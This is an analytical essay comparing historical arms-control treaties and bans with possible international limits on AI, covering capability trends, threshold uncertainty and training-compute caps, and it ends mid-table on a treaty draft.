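In 1922, the five main victors of the First World War signed the Washington Naval Treaty to avoid an expensive race to build warships. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and the faster battle cruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions none of the five could start building one for ten years.

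The treaty limited each cruiser, the next size down, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but set no limit on the total. All five navies were soon building cruisers at or near 10,000 tons, so the maximum became the standard size and the arms race shifted to cruisers. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a total. The United States, Britain and Japan settled on one in London in 1930, after eight years of building.

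Tonnage was also hard to check. The treaty measured a ship's weight fully equipped but without fuel. A rival could count ships and guns but could not weigh a hull. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British dockyard staff found that it weighed well over 10,000 tons. Italy also declared its new battleship *Littorio* at 35,000 tons, but it actually weighed over 40,000.

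The treaty ended because Japan withdrew, not because of cheating. Japan had long resented being allowed three tons for every five American ones. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of arms limits since ancient times, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) credit the naval agreements with 14 years of restraint. Britain, the United States and France signed a further treaty in 1936, whose limits would rise if Japan stayed out.

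### Launchers and warheads

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I), which froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. They counted launchers because satellites could see missile silos and submarines, but the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles, which added 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union did the same with larger missiles, and both countries' long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

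SALT II, signed in 1979, set equal ceilings and limited the number of missiles with multiple warheads. The US Senate never approved it, but both governments broadly kept to it until 1986, when President Reagan accused the Soviets of violations and abandoned the limits.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 counted warheads as well as launchers. Its counting rules allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and both met those limits by the 2001 deadline. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not deployed, according to Good Authority, a political science site.

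The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, notes that such treaties helped reduce the world's nuclear stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The end of the Cold War also contributed by removing much of the reason for arsenals that large, and in 1991 both governments withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty.

### How inspectors checked a number

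Under New START, each government regularly told the other how many missiles, bombers and warheads it had deployed. Inspectors could visit bases with deployed weapons up to ten times a year. At a missile base, they chose one missile, counted its warheads and checked the count against the number their hosts had declared for it.

This turned one large number into many small yes-or-no questions. Suppose a state secretly added warheads to one in ten of its missiles. Inspectors who checked ten missiles a year at random would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one discrepancy within a year and 88 per cent within two. If the state had added warheads to only one missile in 100, the chance within a year would be about 10 per cent. Inspections therefore catch large violations much more reliably than small ones, which is usually good enough because a few extra warheads make little difference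 to a country that already has 1,550.

The declarations also gave both governments the same figure to rely on, like the public thermometer in the witness model described earlier. In September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the total did not match the actual number of weapons. This caused no dispute because both sides had agreed to the counting rule in advance.

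*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines three types of nuclear treaty and finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each, although weaker predecessors did fail. Strong systems are uncommon. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and infer that rivals accept inspectors only when they feel both vulnerable and able to trust each other. Their count covers only new agreements, and inspections under existing ones could continue, as START's did until 2009.

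Equal totals also helped. SALT I had allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, so Congress asked for equal limits in future treaties. Britain and the United States, which had equal shares under the naval treaties, wanted to continue the treaties in 1936. Japan, France and Italy had smaller shares. Japan left, and France and Italy had already refused to join the 1930 limits on cruisers.

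Scharre and Lamberth add that the Soviet-American treaties could last despite their complicated rules because only two governments had to agree on them. The rules also covered what each side built and deployed in peacetime, when neither was under pressure to use every weapon it had.

### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, but said it would keep to the limits. In its report on 2024, the American government judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In the same report, the government expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's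 *New START on the Brink*.

The United States did not retaliate, so Russia could have tried salami tactics, but the report on 2024 gives no sign that Russia went further. Russia may have seen little use in a few dozen more warheads, or may have feared that the United States, which could add warheads of its own, would respond to a larger breach.

In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, as Liang (2026) recounts in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

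That is reciprocal restraint around a number that no longer has legal force. The number 1,550 stands out from 1,500 or 1,600 only because both countries had lived with it for years, so it works as a focal point by precedent. According to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*, there was no sign in February that either side had deployed more weapons, but an American official also said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the limits.

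The arrangement is fragile because neither side can inspect the other and both hold reserve warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* points out. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told senators that Russia could load its reserves faster than the United States if the limits broke down.

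The United States also wants a new treaty to cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China has just over 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A freeze would hold China at about an eighth of either rival's total, while an equal ceiling at the American level would let China expand its arsenal to about eight times its current size.

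The presidents of the three countries met in Shenzhen in November and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A limit of zero would avoid the argument over shares, but none of the three countries is willing to give up nuclear weapons.

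### What happened to the bans

In 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. They feared attacks on undefended cities, and the promise was easy to make because balloons were then of little use for bombing. It lapsed, and when governments renewed it in 1907, Germany, France and several other powers did not join. Italian airmen bombed Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911. In August 1914, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians.

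Submarines were more useful by the time governments tried to restrain them. Britain proposed a complete ban in 1921, but France and others refused. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 instead required a submarine to warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew. Britain armed its merchant ships, which could also report a submarine's position by radio. Germany followed the rules at the start of the Second World War but began to relax them within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

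Limits on bombing cities failed in a similar way. Early in the war, Britain and Germany both tried to confine their attacks on each other to military targets, which were often in or near cities. On 24 August 1940, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and each side then saw its own raids as retaliation. A mistake could look like a deliberate breach because the rule allowed some bombing and depended on where the bombs fell.

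The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the most important case of great powers banning a weapon they already had and valued. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspections continued until 2001. Russia later tested a forbidden cruise missile. The United States formally accused it of a violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Both governments had also complained that the treaty did not bind China.

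The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has lasted without inspections. It forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think this narrow scope explains much of the ban's success, since armies can legally get a similar battlefield effect.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty required more of its members, who had destroyed more than 53 million anti-personnel mines by 2022. The United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some of Russia's neighbours decided they needed mines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine could not lawfully leave during the war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty.

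The table compares these cases with two more numerical treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors for defence against long-range missiles, later 100. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, aircraft and other equipment.

| Limit | Type | How states checked it | Years kept | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Number | Own observation | 14 (1922–36), with some oversized ships | Japan gave lawful notice |
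| SALT I and II | Number | Satellites | 14 (1972–86), with disputed breaches | United States abandoned the limits |
| ABM Treaty | Number | Satellites | 30 (1972–2002), with one major breach, later corrected | United States lawfully withdrew |
| START | Number | Data exchange, inspection | 15 (1994–2009) | Expired, and New START replaced it |
| CFE Treaty | Number | Data exchange, inspection | 15 (1992–2007) | Russia suspended it, then withdrew in 2023 |
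| New START | Number | Data exchange and inspection at first | 15 (2011–26), with a possible small excess | Expired with no replacement |
| Balloon bombing | Ban | No formal checks | 5 (1899–1904) | Lapsed, and major powers did not renew it |
| Merchant ships and submarines | Rule on use | Reports of sinkings | A few weeks of war (1939) | Collapsed in fighting |
| INF Treaty | Ban | Inspection until 2001, then satellites | At most 24 of the 31 years in force (1988–2019) | Russian breach, then American withdrawal |
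| Blinding lasers | Ban | No formal checks | 28 so far | Still in force |
| Anti-personnel mines | Ban | Members' own reports | 27 so far | Still in force, but five members have left |

The dates for the CFE Treaty come from Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*.

### A wider count

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control and rate the outcome of each. Among the entries with a known outcome, 22 are outright bans on a weapon or on its deployment in some place, and they rate 18 of these as wholly or largely successful. Four entries set numerical limits, and only one, which covers the treaties from SALT I to New START, was still rated a success in 2022. Another four, such as the rules on submarines, allow states to use a weapon only in some circumstances, and none was a clear success.

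The low success rate for numerical limits depends on how the entries are divided. The one successful entry combines five nuclear agreements. If each were counted separately, numerical limits would have succeeded in five cases out of eight instead of one out of four. The entries for bans also include bans on putting weapons on the moon, in Antarctica and on the seabed, where few governments had much reason to put any.

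Scharre and Lamberth argue that simple bans work better, but they mainly compare them with conditional rules on wartime use. In their account, a limit's success depends on whether states want it and whether it is practical. States want a limit when a weapon's cruelty or danger outweighs its military value. A limit is practical when the line is clear, armed forces can comply, rivals can see whether they do, and few countries need to agree. A numerical treaty can meet all these conditions, as START did.

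### Why the comparison is uneven

Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, the two legal scholars whose work Scharre and Lamberth build on, both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important influence on whether states will limit it. The mine treaty is a useful test because its wording stayed the same between 1997 and 2025 while the danger from Russia changed. All five countries that left the treaty border Russia. Norway also borders Russia and stayed, so the danger alone did not determine whether a country left, but the simplicity of the ban did not keep the other five in.

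Lifespans are also misleading because several numerical treaties lasted about 15 years only because their terms set that length. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that START had a 15-year term and that New START had a ten-year term with a possible five-year extension. The ABM Treaty, a numerical limit, and the INF Treaty, a ban, had no end dates and lasted 30 and 31 years. The same two rivals signed both, and the United States withdrew from both, so this pair gives almost no support to the idea that bans last longer than numerical limits.

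The ABM Treaty also recovered from a serious breach. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Russia never admitted that its missile broke the INF Treaty, but the range of a truck-mounted missile is much easier to explain away than a radar the size of a large building.

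Governments put expiry dates in numerical treaties deliberately, however, because a number that suits both sides today may not suit them in 15 years, after one has grown stronger or invented something new. They must then agree on the number again at each renewal. A ban needs no such adjustment unless a government wants the weapon back. This is a weakness of numerical limits, even if lawful expiry is much less damaging than cheating.

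Numerical treaties have also faced an easier test in one respect, because nearly all of them applied in peacetime, while rules on submarines and bombing had to survive a world war. Bans such as the mine treaty have a different advantage. Governments that want the weapon can stay out and do not count as violators.

### Treaties with both kinds of limit

A treaty that contains both a number and a prohibition avoids some of these problems, because the governments and the period are the same for both. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned explosive bullets and shells lighter than 400 grams. Armies have since abandoned the weight limit and now routinely fire grenades and other explosive rounds below it. They still treat bullets designed to explode inside a person as a different kind of weapon, and have not commonly used them.

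The Washington Naval Treaty offers a closer comparison. Japan built several cruisers over the 10,000-ton limit but kept to the ban on starting new battleships, which the 1930 treaty extended to the end of 1936. It laid down its next battleship in November 1937, after the limits had expired. The United States and Britain also waited until 1937, apart from two British ships that the treaty had allowed. Part of the reason must be that a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, whereas an extra thousand tons in a cruiser may escape notice. The Depression also left governments with less money for battleships.

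The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile, but it defined that class with numbers. When the United States accused Russia of breaking the ban, Russia put the missile on display in January 2019 and said its range was 480 kilometres, just under the 500-kilometre threshold. The two governments therefore argued about a measurement, as they might have under a numerical cap.

The 2008 ban on cluster munitions has numbers in its definitions too. Members promise never to use these weapons, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. But the definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten bombs if each one weighs more than four kilograms, aims at a single target and can disable itself. Australia wanted such an exception to keep its anti-tank shells. Scharre and Lamberth think the detailed definition made agreement possible and the simple promise still helps to stigmatise the weapon.

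These few cases support a modest version of the claim. States have complied with bans better than with numerical limits when violations would be easy to see and they could accept giving up the weapon. They usually accepted only numerical limits on the weapons they most wanted to keep, and those limits held best when inspectors could count the limited items and each side had the same limit.

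## Does AI progress have natural breaks where a line could go?

A simple ban needs something distinct to forbid, and AI progress has few obvious breaks where a line could go. Broad measures of AI capability have risen fairly steadily, and sudden jumps on single tests depend partly on how researchers run the tests. Nobody knows where dangerous capabilities begin, which makes it harder for rivals to stop short of them. But governments can agree to treat a boundary as important even where there is no natural break, as they did with the boundary between small nuclear weapons and conventional ones.

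### The nuclear firebreak

A firebreak in a forest is a strip of cleared ground that stops a fire because nothing on it will burn. Strategists use the word for a recognised gap between two kinds of action that keeps a war from escalating by small steps. The best-known firebreak separates nuclear from conventional weapons, even though the smallest nuclear weapons were weaker than the largest conventional bombs. Schelling pointed out that "conventional" can mean either ordinary or established by agreement, and he thought the special status of nuclear weapons was a convention in the second sense.

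The neutron bomb tested that convention. It was a small nuclear weapon whose radiation could kill people at distances where its blast and heat did only moderate damage, so it might stop an army without flattening the towns around it. American officials debated it in the early 1960s and again under President Carter. Opponents feared that because it seemed milder than other nuclear weapons, commanders would be tempted to use it where they could not use the others, and that each use would make the next, larger weapon easier to justify. Carter put off production in 1978. His successor, Ronald Reagan, had some built, but no country has used one in war.

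Engineers also proposed using nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as blasting new riverbeds in northern Russia, harbours in developing countries and a canal to carry water around part of the Nile. Schelling thought the decisive objection was that these projects would accustom the world to nuclear explosions. In the 1970s, somebody proposed setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam for clean electricity. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts reject the idea unanimously, as if the objections were too obvious to state.

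They may have been too cautious, because the Soviet Union carried out more than 100 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988 and the tradition against using nuclear weapons in war survived. But peaceful explosions caused another problem, because the same device could serve as a weapon. When India described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as peaceful, its neighbours still had reason to worry.

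The nuclear line also began as more than a convention, because in 1945 the difference in kind came with an enormous jump in power. The Hiroshima bomb was more than a thousand times as powerful as any conventional bomb of the Second World War. By the time the United States could make very small nuclear weapons, people had treated nuclear weapons as a separate category for about 15 years, and they extended the prohibition to the small ones. They could also point to a physical difference, since a nuclear explosion of any size leaves radioactive traces that a conventional one does not.

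### Steady growth

AI has had no comparable jump. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Thirteen models held the record in turn between then and June 2026. The first improvement, from OpenAI's o1-mini to its o1, was 6 points, and no later one exceeded 3.2.

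Most of these steps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 162, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 159 to 165. A treaty limit of 160 would have fallen inside the intervals of seven models released between March and July 2026. Two governments making their own estimates could have disagreed about whether each of the seven exceeded the limit. In the witness model described earlier, such uncertainty near a cut-off discourages each country from punishing a breach.

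METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold a year, since

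2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

Time horizons have some attractive round numbers, such as a day or a working week, but nothing special happens to a model when it passes one. If the trend continued, models would reach a limit set at twice the current level in less than four months.

It is hard to tell exactly where a model is on this curve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that one model's horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. But it also found that a systematic error in estimates of how long people take to do the tasks could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in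 either direction. Governments could therefore agree on how fast AI was improving and still disagree about whether a model had crossed a line.

### Sudden jumps on single tests

Progress can look much more abrupt on a single test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, and by November the best models had passed 70 per cent. On an older test, ARC-AGI-2, the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24 to 91 per cent in a year, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

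The size of such a jump depends on the test conditions, which makes it a less natural place for a line than it might seem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the 62.7 per cent came from a standard set-up, in which the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that preserved more of its earlier reasoning, the same model scored 99.9 per cent. A limit of 80 per cent would have made it legal under one set-up and illegal under the other. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an older model. A developer could easily change two settings after an inspection, and a rival would find the improvement difficult to see.

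Steady progress can also produce jumps when a task requires many steps in a row. If a game takes 50 correct moves, a player's chance of finishing it is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power of 50.

| Chance of getting each move right | Chance of finishing the game |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

Wei and co-authors (2022) described "emergent abilities", which seemed absent from small language models but present in larger ones. Schaeffer and co-authors (2023) replied that many of these apparent jumps came from scoring methods that gave no credit for partly correct answers, and that other measures showed smoother improvement.

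Later evidence mostly favours the view that general capability improves gradually, though faster than before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted that training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced any very large jumps. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. METR's latest figure is equivalent to a doubling time of about 110 days.

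A dangerous ability could appear quickly without any break in the broader trend to warn governments. For example, an AI system that gets 95 per cent of the steps in a cyberattack right may nearly always fail, while one that gets 99 per cent right may usually succeed.

### The nearest thing to a break

The clearest change in the trend came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress from around then on three of four measures. Reasoning models brought a single jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer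 can easily check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other subjects.

Governments could in principle have banned reasoning models, a limit on the kind of model rather than on its capability, but a ban would not have kept capability below any particular level for long. On Epoch AI's index, o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the previous record, about as much as models without reasoning gained in a year. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, had overtaken o1-mini by February 2025. The two kinds of model overlapped in ability, as small nuclear weapons and large conventional bombs overlap in power, but unlike those weapons they had no history of separate treatment to support a line between them.

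The ban would also have been hard to define. Epoch AI describes the split as "not a perfectly clean dichotomy", because developers made several changes in the same few months. They used more computing power to answer each question, trained models more heavily by rewarding correct answers, and had them write out their reasoning. A developer could have dropped the one change the ban mentioned and kept the other two.

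There was also little time to act. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's. Epoch AI did not publish its analysis of the change in trend until April 2026. A new method can be recognisable on the day it appears, but confirming that it has changed the rate of progress requires later data, and by then rivals may already depend on the method.

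### When nobody knows where the danger starts

A line could also go just below the point where AI becomes dangerous, if governments knew where that point was. Economists have studied a similar problem in climate change, where emissions above some unknown level might cause a catastrophe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 German students into groups of ten and gave each student money to buy chips for the group. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member, but everyone lost €15 if the group bought fewer than a threshold number. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

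When the students knew that the threshold was 150, eight groups out of ten reached it. The most common contribution was 15 chips, an equal share, which the researchers call "the obvious focal point". In each of the other two groups, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. All ten groups reached 150 when the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, groups bought only 77 chips on average. Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four still had at least an 80 per cent chance of it.

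When the threshold is known, every chip is decisive. If nine students have bought 135 chips and the tenth buys 14 instead of 15, that student saves €1 and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the usual payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone would gain if they all bought more, but each student does better by leaving it to the others.

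More generally, if the threshold could be anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth buying when 15/*W* is at least 0.95, its price minus the €0.05 it pays back. Cooperation should therefore fail once *W* exceeds

15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with five ranges and ten groups per range.

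| Where the threshold could be | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 stopped every group from reaching safety. It also made promises less reliable, because students had less reason to keep them.

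Narrowing the range later does not fully solve the problem. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave some groups a warning halfway through a ten-round game. A warning accurate to within 10 per cent helped, though not reliably, but one accurate to within 30 per cent did not. By comparison, the upper end of Cotra's interval was more than five times the central estimate.

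Cooperation also depends on how much it costs to reach the threshold. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a later experiment with 750 people that raised the contribution groups needed. When a known threshold required half of the players' money, every group reached it. When it required three-quarters, only 64 per cent did. When the threshold was uncertain, 80 per cent of groups still contributed half of their money, and 28 per cent contributed three-quarters. So groups can cooperate when a threshold is uncertain and fail to when it is known, especially when safety is expensive.

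### What this means for AI

Nobody can place the danger threshold for AI to within anything like 10 per cent. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that engineers can usually specify how a nuclear plant or an aircraft might fail, but not how general-purpose AI systems might fail in open-ended environments. They find no consensus on how best to model the risks. A government asked to stop at a particular capability level can therefore argue that the danger probably starts a little higher, and its rival can make the same argument at the next level.

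The experiments leave room for restraint, because their result depends on a loss of €15 and chips that cost €1. If the loss had been €100, the same formula would have put the dividing line at about 105 chips, and paying for safety would have been worthwhile even if the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Governments convinced that advanced AI could kill most of their citizens might likewise hold back despite great uncertainty about when that would happen. But governments disagree far more about the size of the danger than the students did, because the students' possible losses ranged only from €10 to €20.

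AI is also harder because a state that goes further than its rival may gain a military or economic lead, while a student who bought fewer chips saved a few euros. But two governments that can watch each other over many years have chances to respond, which students in a single round did not. Even under uncertainty, more than a third of the students bought exactly ten chips, the number available at the low price. Rivals might similarly accept undemanding measures, such as sharing incident reports, long before they accept a demanding limit on what they build.

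### Making a line by convention

Rivals do not need to know where the danger starts if they can agree on a line and penalize anyone who crosses it. Suppose the students facing a threshold between 100 and 200 could have imposed a €15 fine on anyone who bought fewer than 20 chips. A student who bought none would have saved €10, after allowing for the lost payments, but paid the €15 fine. Everyone would then have had a reason to buy 20, which would have made the group safe wherever the threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and used trade restrictions to give countries a similar reason to join.

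The line can be quite artificial. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb air bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. According to Schelling, Chinese aircraft from Manchuria respected this rule by touching their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way. The touchdown had little military meaning, but it kept each side's conduct within a rule that both recognised. Schelling's distinction between equipment and troops was similar. He thought a single company of American infantry would count as more involvement in a war than $5 billion worth of supplies.

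A self-enforcing line for AI would have to follow a difference that outsiders could recognise without estimating a model's ability. A score of 160 on an index or a time horizon of a week would not qualify. A specific act, or a role given to an AI system, might qualify if governments could find out when it happened.

Governments would then have to refuse exceptions, including useful ones. The world lost fairly little by refusing them for nuclear weapons, because it could manage without neutron bombs or canals dug with nuclear explosives. It would lose much more with AI if the line excluded systems that also designed medicines or found software flaws. Governments would find it easier to defend a line around something with few valuable peaceful uses, since companies and ministries would have less reason to ask for an exemption.

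Officials can also weaken a convention on purpose. Schelling warned that someone who dislikes a barrier may try to break it when little is at stake, so that it won't constrain them later. Public commitments make this harder. Schelling's strongest argument for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was that ratification by nearly 200 countries would strengthen the convention against using nuclear weapons, even though the treaty formally covers only testing.

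Timing may be the greatest difficulty. People already saw nuclear weapons as a separate category when the smallest ones arrived, so those fell under an existing prohibition. In AI, rivals can copy a new method within months. A convention would therefore have the best chance if governments announced it before anyone had crossed the line, while they would still give up little by keeping to it.

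## Can a fixed amount of training compute serve as the line?

A cap on training compute is probably the most practical numerical limit on AI that anyone has proposed, but it would make a weak line by itself. Inspectors could measure training runs at declared sites, and the largest sites are hard to hide. But treaty drafters disagree by a factor of 1,000 about where to put the cap, and rivals would have to keep changing it because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute every year. A rule against undeclared clusters of AI chips would be easier to keep, because finding one would prove a breach whatever the chips had been doing.

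### Counting operations

Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, until its outputs improve. As a rule of thumb, this takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

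An inspector could also estimate the total from chip use. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total would be 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about 20 per cent more. Unless the treaty specified one way of counting, two governments could therefore disagree about a run close to a cap even if the developer hid nothing.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour compute because it is objective and lets governments act before a dangerous model exists. Tests of a model's abilities come later and can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's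 capabilities before training it.

Scher and colleagues also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, which is the opposite of the usual argument for simple bans. One precedent they cite is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty supports their argument only partly, because American officials spent years accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, based on seismic readings that other experts disputed. The United States ratified the treaty only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

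### Thresholds in law

Several laws already use compute thresholds. The laws below impose extra duties on developers of the largest models, such as publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents, but none of them forbids training above its threshold.

| Law or proposal | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force, with enforcement of these duties due from August 2026 |
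| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed and amended, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Passed, and awaiting signature in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, in the US Congress | 10²⁶ | Discussion draft released in June 2026 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the American measures define a frontier model in largely the same way. California's was the first of these state laws to take effect, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

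The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework also use a reference point near 10²⁶, and describes a proposal for an international band from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. Precedent therefore makes 10²⁶ the best candidate for a focal point. But a government that requires a report at 10²⁶ has not agreed to stop there, and the proposed band is too wide to serve as a bright line, since its top is ten times its bottom.

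These thresholds are already becoming outdated. The EU's threshold reflects the technology of 2023, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. New York has partly moved away from compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended law identifies "large" developers by annual revenue above $500 million instead of the original compute test.

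### Caps in treaty proposals

Treaty drafters want thresholds that would stop training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a strict cap. Scher and colleagues choose 10²⁴, Al Ramiah and colleagues choose 10²⁵, and the other two choose 10²⁷. None of the four uses 10²⁶, the number with the most support in law. All of these numbers are equally round, so a negotiator who wanted a looser cap could always propose the next power of ten.

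The strictest of these drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Scher and colleagues wrote it as the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead.

| Activity | Rule in the institute's draft |
|---|---|
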